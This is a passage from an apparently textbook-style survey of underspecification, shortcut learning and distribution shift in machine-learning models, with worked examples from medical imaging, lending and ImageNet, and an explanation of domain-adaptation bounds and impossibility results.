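For a real network, nobody can list all the models with equal test scores, so D'Amour and colleagues retrain the same pipeline several times, changing only the seed or a similarly minor detail, and confirm that the copies have nearly equal test scores. They then give every copy the same stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. If the copies differ far more on a stress test than on the ordinary test, and the differences are too large or too systematic to be sampling noise, the pipeline does not determine that behaviour.

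They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between copies. They also fine-tuned (further trained) 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT) on ImageNet. BiT is a larger network that its developers had already trained on another, much bigger collection. They stress-tested both networks on ImageNet photographs artificially degraded at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

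| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores differed more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary photographs did not help predict which copies would do best on the degraded photographs.

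Much simpler models have the same problem. A genetic risk score adds up small contributions from many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that they are nearly interchangeable in the data, so analysts group them into clusters and use one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure by varying which variant they took from each cluster, using data from mostly British volunteers. The scores performed about equally well on other British volunteers but varied much more on volunteers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A popular tool's standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British group but had no advantage on the non-British group.

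In medical imaging the evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size didn't explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies with similar calibration on all four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions seemed to vary more within skin types than overall, but only one of the four skin types tested stood out from sampling noise (p = 0.03). With four independent tests, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

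D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that used the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals do routine blood tests in the morning and often order extra ones at other times for patients who need closer watching, so the time of a test reflects how staff work as well as the state of the patient's kidneys. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, with five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The versions performed worse on the altered records and differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different moments. A preliminary version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the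 model did not need to rely on time to perform well there, as underspecification implies.

#### Disagreement about individual cases

Models with equal scores can also disagree without any distribution shift. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, a term Marx, Calmon and Ustun used in the title of a 2019 paper. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, although their accuracies differed by only about 0.1 percentage points. They disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images.

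A lender could swap one such model for another and see no change in its overall error rate. If the two disagreed as often as the ResNet-50 copies did, about one applicant in six would get a different decision. The Hoeffding guarantee would still hold for both models, because it concerns each model's average error and doesn't limit how often they disagree.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules that a network might learn by the range of data on which they work. Some rules work only on the training examples. Others also work on new cases from P. Of these, some keep working when conditions change, and the rest, called shortcuts, fail.

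Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, in the other two corners. A network could therefore use shape, position or the number of white pixels to score well on test pictures with the same arrangement. Their network relied on position, and did no better than guessing once they moved the objects. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, could not have learned to rely on position.

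The stars and moons example is a case of underspecification because a model that classified by shape would have scored equally well on the test. Retraining with new seeds might not have exposed the problem, since if a network's design strongly favours position, fifty retrained copies may all learn to use position. Disagreement between copies is evidence of underspecification, but the problem can also exist when they all agree, because there may be a better model with the same score that the training pipeline never produces.

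#### Ink marks

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas. The researchers photographed each mole with and without ink. Without ink, the network flagged 22 of the 23 melanomas and wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles, a specificity of 84.1%. With ink, it flagged all 23 melanomas but also 58 benign moles, and specificity fell to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the mole, the network wrongly flagged only three benign moles.

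Since the moles were the same in both sets, this is good evidence that the ink caused the extra false alarms. Why the model relies on ink is less certain. The researchers suggest that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images. D'Amour and colleagues treat the case as structural conflict. A doctor who marks a mole may know things that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model on P would use the ink. But in use, the model is supposed to help the doctor judge the mole, which may not have been marked yet.

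#### The hospital as a clue

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia models worked at other hospitals. According to Geirhos and colleagues' summary, a model that did well on scans from its own hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and this helped it a lot in predicting pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

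Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and half from one where 2% do. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at the first the same score, and every patient at the second the same lower score. Researchers often evaluate such models by AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. This model's AUC is 0.76 across both hospitals, which looks respectable, but 0.5 within each one, the same as guessing.

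This too is probably structural conflict. If a scan leaves any doubt about the diagnosis, the hospital's pneumonia rate helps predict the label on P, so an accurate model should use it. The Covid model described earlier was an extreme case, because it could get every label right just by recognising the dataset.

Networks can also change their answers after alterations to the input that people can't see, which Geirhos and colleagues attribute partly to shortcuts.

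A shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy as long as it holds in Q. The token could keep helping at the hospitals that supplied the scans if their pneumonia rates stay the same. Some philosophers conclude that a model's use of odd features matters only if it makes the model less accurate in practice. Vandenburgh disagrees and compares such a model to a stopped clock. Someone who glances at the clock at the right moment has a true belief about the time but doesn't know the time, because the belief could easily have been false. The point also matters in practice to patients, because a hospital whose model depends on a token has to notice when someone changes the token, and it can't do that if nobody knows that the model uses it.

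### How much depends on the seed

The ImageNet results support the claim that underspecification is a key cause of failure less strongly than the large differences between copies suggest. On pixelated photographs, ResNet-50 lost an average of 56 percentage points of accuracy. If the copies' scores followed a normal distribution, the best of the 50 would have reached about 25%. Choosing that copy would have recovered roughly five of the 56 points, and all the copies shared the rest of the loss. On ObjectNet, which is closer to what a camera might capture in use, the best copy would have beaten the average by about half a point.

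D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed explores only a small part of what a pipeline leaves unspecified. Optimisers, learning rates and methods of setting the initial weights are also chosen by convention, and they expect that varying these would reveal many more models with equal scores. That is plausible, but it means that their numbers give only a lower limit on the size of the problem. The evidence is stronger for particular behaviours, such as the kidney model's use of the clock, than for overall losses of accuracy.

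#### Scale and pretraining

Larger models don't clearly avoid the problem. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated photographs, but more than twice as much when the contrast changed. On ImageNet, BiT's error rate was 13.8%, compared with 24.1% for ResNet-50, and disagreement between copies was 6.4%, compared with 16.0%. However, all 30 BiT copies started from the same pretrained network, which probably made them agree more, and the experiment doesn't show how much a new pretraining run would have changed.

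D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times, which gave 100 models. On one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, all of them had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how much "he" or "she" affected how likely each model was to link the pronoun to a given profession, and compared this with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models and was almost unrelated to accuracy. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. A company that downloads a pretrained model may therefore inherit a tendency that doesn't show up in its own test scores.

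BERT is tiny by current standards, and repeating the experiment on a leading model would require pretraining it several times. Adding training data does not automatically remove shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets. For example, if people mostly photograph cows on grass, a million more photographs of cows will mostly show them on grass.

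Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually cope better with shift, as Corso and colleagues found in two of their three tasks. This is compatible with the weak correlations among the ResNet-50 copies, because ordinary accuracy helps to predict accuracy under shift when models differ widely, but is nearly useless when they all have the same score.

#### Ensembles

Developers can reduce their dependence on the seed by averaging the predictions of an ensemble, which is several copies of a model trained with different seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collected measurements from earlier studies that had retrained medical-imaging models with different seeds. The scores of single models typically had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In one task, finding cancer in lymph nodes,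 ensembles reduced the standard deviation from 2.4 points of AUC to 0.5.

A one-point variation in scores is enough to make many comparisons between methods unreliable. Suppose method A beats method B by one point in a single run of each, and seeds shift each score by a standard deviation of one point. The difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, points. With no prior reason to favour either method, there is a 24% chance that B is better on average, even if the test set is unlimited. A would have to win by 2.3 points to bring this chance down to 5%. Sanchez and colleagues also include the error from a limited test set, and in their simulations they needed a lead of more than three points to be confident that one method was better.

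Their estimates come from small datasets, with 16 to 188 test cases, and they expect less variation on larger ones. They also measure something slightly different from underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it, because the copies' ordinary test scores differ. With so few test cases, two models with the same risk can get different scores because they make different mistakes.

An ensemble protects a developer from an unlucky seed, but its members can share a defect. When D'Amour and colleagues averaged their ResNet-50 copies, accuracy improved on ordinary photographs and on the stress tests. On pixelated photographs, however, no average beat the best single copy, even when it included all 50. Averaging partly cancels errors that differ from copy to copy, but not a weakness that most copies share. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a model that behaves well over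 averaging good and bad ones. But a developer can identify the best copy only with a stress test that represents the conditions of use.

### Choosing the right stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A developer can compare accuracy between groups within the test set, as with the skin types, or measure it on data that differ from P in a known way, as with the new camera. A contrastive test changes one thing about a single input, as with the photographs of moles with and without ink, and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The main difficulty is that a developer has to suspect the ink before testing for it.

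Clinical knowledge can help expose faults in a model that test accuracy doesn't show. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a model of prostate cancer risk by plotting its predictions against one variable at a time. If clinicians expect risk only to rise with a variable, a dip in the curve is a warning. This check needs no data from a new hospital, but it covers only relationships that clinicians already know. The paper also studies what happens when developers build clinicians' experience into the model, under different degrees of underspecification.

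Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. For example, a model that copes with spelling mistakes may still fail on negation. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 BERT models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the ordinary test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, except where two tests probed the same behaviour.

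Geirhos and colleagues propose that a good test should involve a clear shift, have a well-defined right answer and be hard for most current models. The last condition makes sense for research, because researchers learn little from an easy test. It is a poor guide for a buyer, because the hardest tests for current models may have little to do with the cases the buyer's model will have to handle. For example, severe pixelation produced the largest differences between copies of ResNet-50, but a hospital with good scanners has more reason to worry about a new camera.

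A stress test uses a sample, so it has the same statistical limits as any other test set. Suppose the developers of the eye-disease model wanted to choose among their ten copies by error rate on the 287 images from the new camera. The formula for several models fixed in advance gives a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Comparing the copies directly on the same images could be more precise, but the developers would probably still need many more labelled images from that camera to find the best copy.

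## The kinds of distribution shift and what can be known about each

To choose a stress test, a developer needs some idea of how the deployment distribution Q will differ from the training distribution P. Some differences are easy to correct, even without new labels, while others don't show up in the data a developer usually has. Researchers therefore classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which stays the same.

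### Two ways to split a distribution

P gives a probability P(X,Y) to every pair of input and outcome, and there are two ways to factorise it:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$$

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y can be written in two ways. P(X)P(Y|X) multiplies how often each input occurs by the chance of each outcome for that input, and P(Y)P(X|Y) multiplies how often each outcome occurs by the chance of each input given that outcome. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes.

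These categories overlap. If a disease becomes rarer, a patient with the same symptoms is less likely to have it, so a label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well. But in that case, Bayes's rule gives the new P(Y|X) exactly. "Concept shift" is most useful as a name for changes in P(Y|X) that this calculation can't account for.

Which part of the distribution stays fixed often depends on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. A disease causes its symptoms, so P(X|Y) may well stay the same when the disease becomes more or less common. A borrower's income and debts affect whether she repays, so P(Y|X) is more likely to stay fixed in that case. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that naming a shift doesn't guarantee that the supposedly stable part is stable, and that the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking.

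"Drift" usually means a shift that happens over time, and it can be of any kind. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage and weather, and fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. (A model's own predictions can also cause drift.)

### Covariate shift

Suppose a bank's model of loan defaults makes wrong predictions for 5% of salaried borrowers and 20% of self-employed borrowers. With nine salaried borrowers for every self-employed one, its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. The bank then buys a lender whose borrowers are 40% salaried and 60% self-employed. On those borrowers the model's error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%, even though it is as accurate as before within each group.

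The bank could have calculated the 14% before the purchase, from its old test data and the new mix. The general method is importance weighting, which gives each old case the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \text{risk on } Q = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\,w(X)\cdot \text{loss}\,\big]$$

Multiplying by w(x) replaces the old frequency of each input with the new one. The expected loss for a given input is the same under both distributions because P(Y|X) hasn't changed. Here a salaried borrower gets a weight of 40/90, or 0.44, and a self-employed borrower gets 60/10, or 6. The bank can use the same weights to retrain the model, so that mistakes about self-employed borrowers count for more.

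Importance weighting requires overlap, meaning every input that can occur in Q must also be possible in P. If the new lender also had farmers as customers, and the bank had never lent to one, their weight would involve division by zero. Thin overlap makes the estimate less precise. In a test set of 1,000 old loans, the 100 self-employed borrowers carry 60% of the total weight, so by the usual rule of thumb the weighted estimate is only about as precise as an unweighted one from 265 loans.

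Nobody can write down P(x) and Q(x) for images, but a developer can instead train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an image a probability c of being new, the image's weight is c/(1 − c), so a probability of 90% gives a weight of 9. The method fails when the two sets are easy to tell apart. With the X-rays described earlier, the classifier could identify the hospital almost every time from a metal token on the scan, and a handful of odd images would then get nearly all the weight.

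### Label shift

A test might detect 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 90% of people without it (its specificity). If 10% of 1,000 patients are ill, the test raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half its alarms are correct. If only 2% are ill, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% are correct. The test is right for 90% of patients in both cases, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see no change.

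The remedy is prior correction, which adjusts the model's probabilities to the new frequency of the outcome. By Bayes's rule, with π for the old prevalence and π′ for the new one,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

When prevalence was 10%, an alarm meant a 50% chance of disease, or odds of 1. At 2% prevalence, those odds are multiplied by (2/98)/(10/90), or 0.184, which gives a probability of about 16%. The hospital doesn't have to retrain the model, but it may want to change the probability at which doctors act.

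The hospital can estimate the new prevalence from the alarm rate, without diagnosing anyone. If a share π′ of patients is ill, the test raises alarms for 0.9π′ + 0.1(1 − π′) of them. An alarm rate of 11.6% therefore implies a prevalence of (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8, or 2%. The estimate is noisy when the disease is rare, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 patients and 0.8 points for 10,000.

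It also requires P(X|Y) to stay fixed. Suppose a new batch of the test has a specificity of 88% instead of 90%. The alarm rate rises to 13.6%. Because the alarm rate alone doesn't distinguish a faulty batch from an outbreak, the formula gives a prevalence of 4.5% when the true prevalence is still 2%.

### Concept shift

Suppose the bank still has its original 90/10 mix, but a recession hits salaried workers. Some who would once have repaid lose their jobs, and the model's error for salaried workers rises from 5% to 15%. The overall error becomes 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 15.5%. This is close to the 14% after the purchase, but the application forms have not changed, so reweighting the old loans would change nothing.

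The bank needs new labels, so it has to wait to see who repays. It doesn't need many to notice the problem, though retraining takes more. Among 200 recent loans to salaried borrowers, the model should make about 10 mistakes at the old error rate and about 30 at the new one, far more than chance would explain.

Old data can still help if the relation has changed only partly. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) consider a spam filter trained on other people's email, whose new user has marked a few messages as spam. They train the filter to minimise α times the error on the new labels plus 1 − α times the error on the old ones. The best α depends on how far apart the two distributions are and how much data there is from each. In an experiment on classifying opinions in text, intermediate values of α did better than using only old data, using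 only new data, or weighting every example equally.

### Selection effects and new classes

Many shifts arise because the training data were never a fair sample. Tamang and colleagues give the example of people who build a handwriting dataset and throw out illegible characters, even though the model will later have to read characters like them.

A developer's options for dealing with selection depend on how the cases were selected. Selection based only on recorded inputs produces a covariate shift, which weighting can correct as long as some cases of each kind remain. Selection based only on the outcome, as when researchers collect equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, produces a label shift.

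Selection is harder to deal with when it depends on something unrecorded. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose that, among applicants who gave the same answers on the application form, half made a good impression at interview and would default at a rate of 5%, while the other half made a bad impression and would default at a rate of 25%. If loan officers lent only to the first half, the default rate in the data for these answers is 5%. A model that replaces the interview will be applied to both halves, whose combined default rate is 15%. P(Y|X) therefore differs between the training data and the applicants, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

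A new class is an outcome that never occurred in training. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a model trained only on dogs and cats. They count this as concept shift, but it can also be seen as a label shift without overlap, since foxes have zero frequency in P. Reweighting the dog and cat images therefore cannot correct for it. If a model is 94% accurate on dogs and cats and 5% of its new images show foxes, its accuracy falls to 89.3%. The developer can add the class with new labelled images, or have the model decline to answer when an input looks unfamiliar, which works only if foxes look different enough from dogs.

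### What unlabelled data cannot show

New inputs arrive immediately and cost little, while labels take time and money to collect. A simple argument shows that a developer cannot detect every kind of shift from the inputs alone.

Suppose a bank has old loans with known outcomes and new applications without outcomes, and that these data are the same in two possible worlds. In the first world, every new applicant behaves as the old data suggest. In the second, every new applicant's outcome is reversed. Any algorithm working from these data must produce the same model in both worlds. If the model's error rate on the new applicants is e in the first world, it is 1 − e in the second, so it is 50% or more in at least one of them.

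A complete reversal is unrealistic, but the argument doesn't depend on one. The recession that raised the error for salaried borrowers by ten points also left the forms unchanged. A real recession would probably change some inputs too, perhaps by lowering stated incomes, and a bank that monitored its inputs might then suspect that repayment had worsened. But it would have to assume that when incomes fall, borrowers at any given income also become less likely to repay, and it can't learn this from the forms.

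Missing overlap causes the same difficulty. Zhao gives a version of the proof in which two worlds have the same labels on every input that can occur in training and opposite labels on all others. If 20% of the cases in Q cannot occur in P, every algorithm will get at least half of them wrong in one of the two worlds, adding at least ten percentage points to its error.

### The adaptation bound

Since no method works for every shift, theorists have looked for conditions under which training on P gives good results on Q. The best-known result is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues for models that sort inputs into two classes. For every classifier h in a family H,

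$$\text{risk of } h \text{ on } Q \;\le\; \text{risk of } h \text{ on } P \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) \;+\; \lambda$$

The first term is the ordinary risk, which a test set measures.

The second term, the divergence, compares the inputs from P and Q. Any two classifiers from H disagree on some fraction of inputs from P and some fraction of inputs from Q. Half of d, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between these two fractions that any pair can produce. A family of simple classifiers gives a smaller value because it can detect fewer differences between P and Q.

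The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of risk on P and risk on Q that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if some classifier in H does well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The risk of h on Q is at most the risk of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q. By the definition of d, this rate exceeds their disagreement on P by at most ½d. Their disagreement on P is at most the sum of their risks on P, since they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

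Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell whether an input came from P or Q. Strictly, the classifier must be one that flags the inputs on which two members of H disagree. If the best such classifier is right 60% of the time on equal numbers of inputs from each, ½d is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.2. With a 6% risk on P and a λ of 2%, the bound on the error on Q is 6% + 20% + 2%, or 28%, plus a margin for estimating the divergence from a finite sample.

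The bound is usually much higher than the actual error. For the bank that bought the other lender, ½d can be as high as 0.5, because the share of self-employed borrowers rose by 50 points. The bound then allows an error of 56.5% plus λ, compared with an actual error of 14%. The bound is this loose because it must cover a classifier that gets every additional self-employed borrower wrong. For the hospital tokens, if two networks in H can disagree exactly where a token appears, ½d is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous, even for a model that ignores the token.

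Concept shift appears only in λ, which no one can estimate without labels from Q. In the recession, the divergence is zero but the error rises by nine points, so λ must be at least nine points. In the world where every label is reversed, any classifier with error e on P has error 1 − e on Q, so λ is 1. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues say they expect labelling rules to differ little in practice. This may be true of spam, where people mostly agree on the labels, but it is an assumption about each application.

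#### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when the only labels come from P, neither a better algorithm nor the assumption of covariate shift can remove the need for these terms. Under covariate shift, a small divergence alone doesn't guarantee success, and neither does a small λ alone. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the error in their constructions exceeds one half with a probability greater than one half.

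One of their examples uses, roughly, 1,000 numbered points along a line. The odd points make up P and have the label 0, and the even points make up Q and have the label 1. The rules in H assign 1 to everything left of some threshold and 0 to everything right of it. Any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so ½d is only 0.002. Covariate shift holds because each point has one fixed label. Yet a model trained on P learns to predict 0 everywhere and gets every case in Q wrong.

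There is no overlap in this example, and a tiny amount would not help. If P gave the even points a total probability of one in a million, overlap would hold formally, but a training set of 10,000 cases would still have a 99% chance of containing no even points.

The example is relevant to images and medical records, where the exact same input hardly ever occurs twice. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that in such settings any pattern of labels in the two samples is compatible with covariate shift. Assuming covariate shift is useful only together with another assumption, for instance that similar X-rays have similar diagnoses. They also show that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks have identical training data.

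All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that a guarantee needs both a small divergence and a small λ, but they don't imply that a model will fail whenever either is large. Unlabelled data from Q also has some proven value. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings where a learner needs very large samples, but most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from Q.

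#### Making the inputs look alike

The bound inspired a family of methods that reduce the divergence directly. They train a network to keep the error on P low while turning inputs into internal features that a second network can't use to distinguish cases from P and Q. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can increase the error on Q.

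In their example, inputs from P lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are labelled 1. Inputs from Q lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are labelled 1. The rule "1 between −½ and 1½" classifies every input correctly. Adding 1 to the inputs from P and subtracting 1 from those from Q makes the two sets look identical, with both filling the range from 0 to 1. But the upper half is now labelled 1 in P, and the lower half is labelled 1 in Q. Any classifier's errors on the two distributions therefore add up to 100%, so aligning the inputs has reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1.

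Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also prove that perfect alignment makes some error unavoidable whenever the outcome is more common in one place than in the other. If 30% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 2% at another, a classifier working from perfectly aligned features must flag the same share of patients at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 28 percentage points.

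### When the mix keeps changing

The bank in the first example knew its new mix of borrowers. Often nobody does, because the mix depends on events still to come. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, studies a world that switches between calm and crisis. If crises make up a share π of the training data and π′ of the period of use, and the model's risk within each regime stays fixed, then

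$$\text{risk on } Q - \text{risk on } P = (\pi' - \pi)\,(\text{risk in crisis} - \text{risk in calm})$$

The same calculation gives the bank's rise of 7.5 points, (0.6 − 0.1) × (20 − 5). A developer can reduce the second factor by building a better model, but cannot control the first.

Poudel turns the formula into a penalty by replacing the second factor with the divergence between calm and crisis inputs, which needs no outcome labels. Poudel tested it on daily prices for ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. In each of 84 windows, five types of model were trained on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested on the following two years. When the penalty was calculated from the actual share of crisis days in those two years, its rank correlation with the gap in performance was 0.729 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.801). When it used only the training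 years, the correlation was 0.084 (−0.097 to 0.272). Calm and crisis days were easy to tell apart, so the difficulty was predicting how many crisis days would come.

The 0.729 correlation between the penalty and the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Poudel calculated the gap by averaging the model's calm and crisis error rates from the later period twice, weighted first by the old share of crisis days and then by the new one. He didn't compare the model's earlier measured error with its later error. The change in the share of crisis days is therefore a factor in both the penalty and the gap, and the penalty's other factor hardly varied (0.93 ± 0.02). A positive correlation would appear even if the difference between the crisis and calm error rates were random noise. The method also can't detect a concept shift within either regime, since all the error rates come from the later period.

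The 0.084 doesn't show that forecasting is hopeless either. The training-only penalty used the chance that a calm day is followed by a crisis day as its forecast, rather than an estimate of the share of crisis days over two years. If crises start after 1% of calm days and last 50 days on average, that chance is 1%, but about a third of all days are crisis days. A better forecast might improve the result, although an eight-year period often contains too few crises to support one.

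Poudel presents the formula as a tool for diagnosis. Once the outcomes are known, a bank can calculate how much of a rise in error is due to the changed mix and look for other causes of the rest. If the training data contain some crises, the bank can also calculate in advance what its error would be at any share of crises. If they contain none, the two-worlds argument applies to the crisis inputs, and Poudel proves that no amount of calm data removes the resulting risk.

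### Features that stay predictive

A developer who can't forecast the mix can look for a model whose error depends less on it. One method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of the group with the highest error instead of the average error. Suppose it gives the bank a model with an error of 8% for salaried borrowers and 12% for self-employed ones. At the old mix the overall error is 8.4%, worse than the original model's 6.5%. At the new mix it is 10.4% instead of 14%, and it can't exceed 12% at any mix of the two groups. The method requires labelled groups, and it gives no protection for a group that is missing from the training data.

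Invariant prediction is meant for settings that are not mixtures of those seen in training. It relies on features whose relation to the outcome stays the same everywhere. The usual reason to expect such features is causal. If smoking causes lung cancer, a hospital can replace its scanners without changing how likely a smoker is to fall ill. By contrast, a link between the make of scanner and cancer would be a shortcut, like the metal token.

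Data from several settings can help separate the two kinds of feature. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are ill. A shadow on the lung gives the right label 80% of the time at both, while a token on the scan gives it 95% of the time at one and 85% at the other. A learner restricted to one feature and trained on the pooled data will pick the token, which is right 90% of the time. At a third hospital, where the token is right only 10% of the time, the model will be too, but one based on the shadow would still be 80% accurate. The token's accuracy already differed between the two training hospitals, which was a sign that it might fail elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation uses such differences in training, by looking for features on which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment. Zhao notes that the exact rule is hard to enforce and that the common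 substitute, a penalty on the gradient, is a heuristic.

The argument assumes that the shortcut's reliability differs between the training environments. If the token had been right 90% of the time at both hospitals, it would have looked as invariant as the shadow. The mechanism that produces the outcome must also be the same in Q, and a new treatment or a recession can change it. The data have to include the causes, or at least features that stand in for them, and the cases mustn't have been selected in a way that distorts their relation to the outcome. Relying only on invariant features also lowers accuracy when the shortcut keeps working. At a third hospital that resembled the first two, the model based on the shadow would be right 80% of the time and the model based on the token 90%.

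Diagnosis raises a further difficulty because the inputs are mostly effects of the disease rather than causes. An alarm from the test described above means a 50% chance of disease where prevalence is 10%, but a 16% chance where it is 2%. P(Y|X) therefore changes with prevalence, even though the test works equally well in both places. A method that required a fixed P(Y|X) would discard this good test, when correcting the prior would be enough. We can't tell from the theory alone how often invariant methods beat ordinary training on real shifts.

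Discarding unstable features can also lose information. The kidney model described earlier used the times of blood tests, which depend on habits that vary between hospitals but also on how ill the patients are. Developers often remove such patterns, hoping the model will transfer better. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, instead used them in an intensive-care dataset. They trained a network on patients admitted on weekdays to jointly predict deaths, when the next tests would come and which of 21 tests staff had done. It transferred to weekend patients better than models that ignored testing patterns. However, this result comes from only one dataset and a fairly mild shift.

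## How much performance is lost under shift: benchmarks and field studies

The adaptation bound on the bank model's error was above 56%, but the actual error was 14%. Bounds this loose can't predict how much performance a model will lose under a real shift, so researchers have to measure it. They have rebuilt old test sets, assembled benchmarks from data that span many hospitals or regions, and followed unchanged models over time. The losses they report range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, and depend heavily on which cases they picked and what they compared.

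### Rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and copied the old labelling instructions. Each model would have scored about the same on the old and new images if the team had reproduced the distribution exactly and almost ten years of intensive work on the benchmarks had done no harm.

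Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and every model they tested was less accurate on them than on the originals. On ImageNet, the losses were mostly between 11 and 14 percentage points, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, the losses ranged from 3 to 15 points, and the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The researchers estimate that the ImageNet loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

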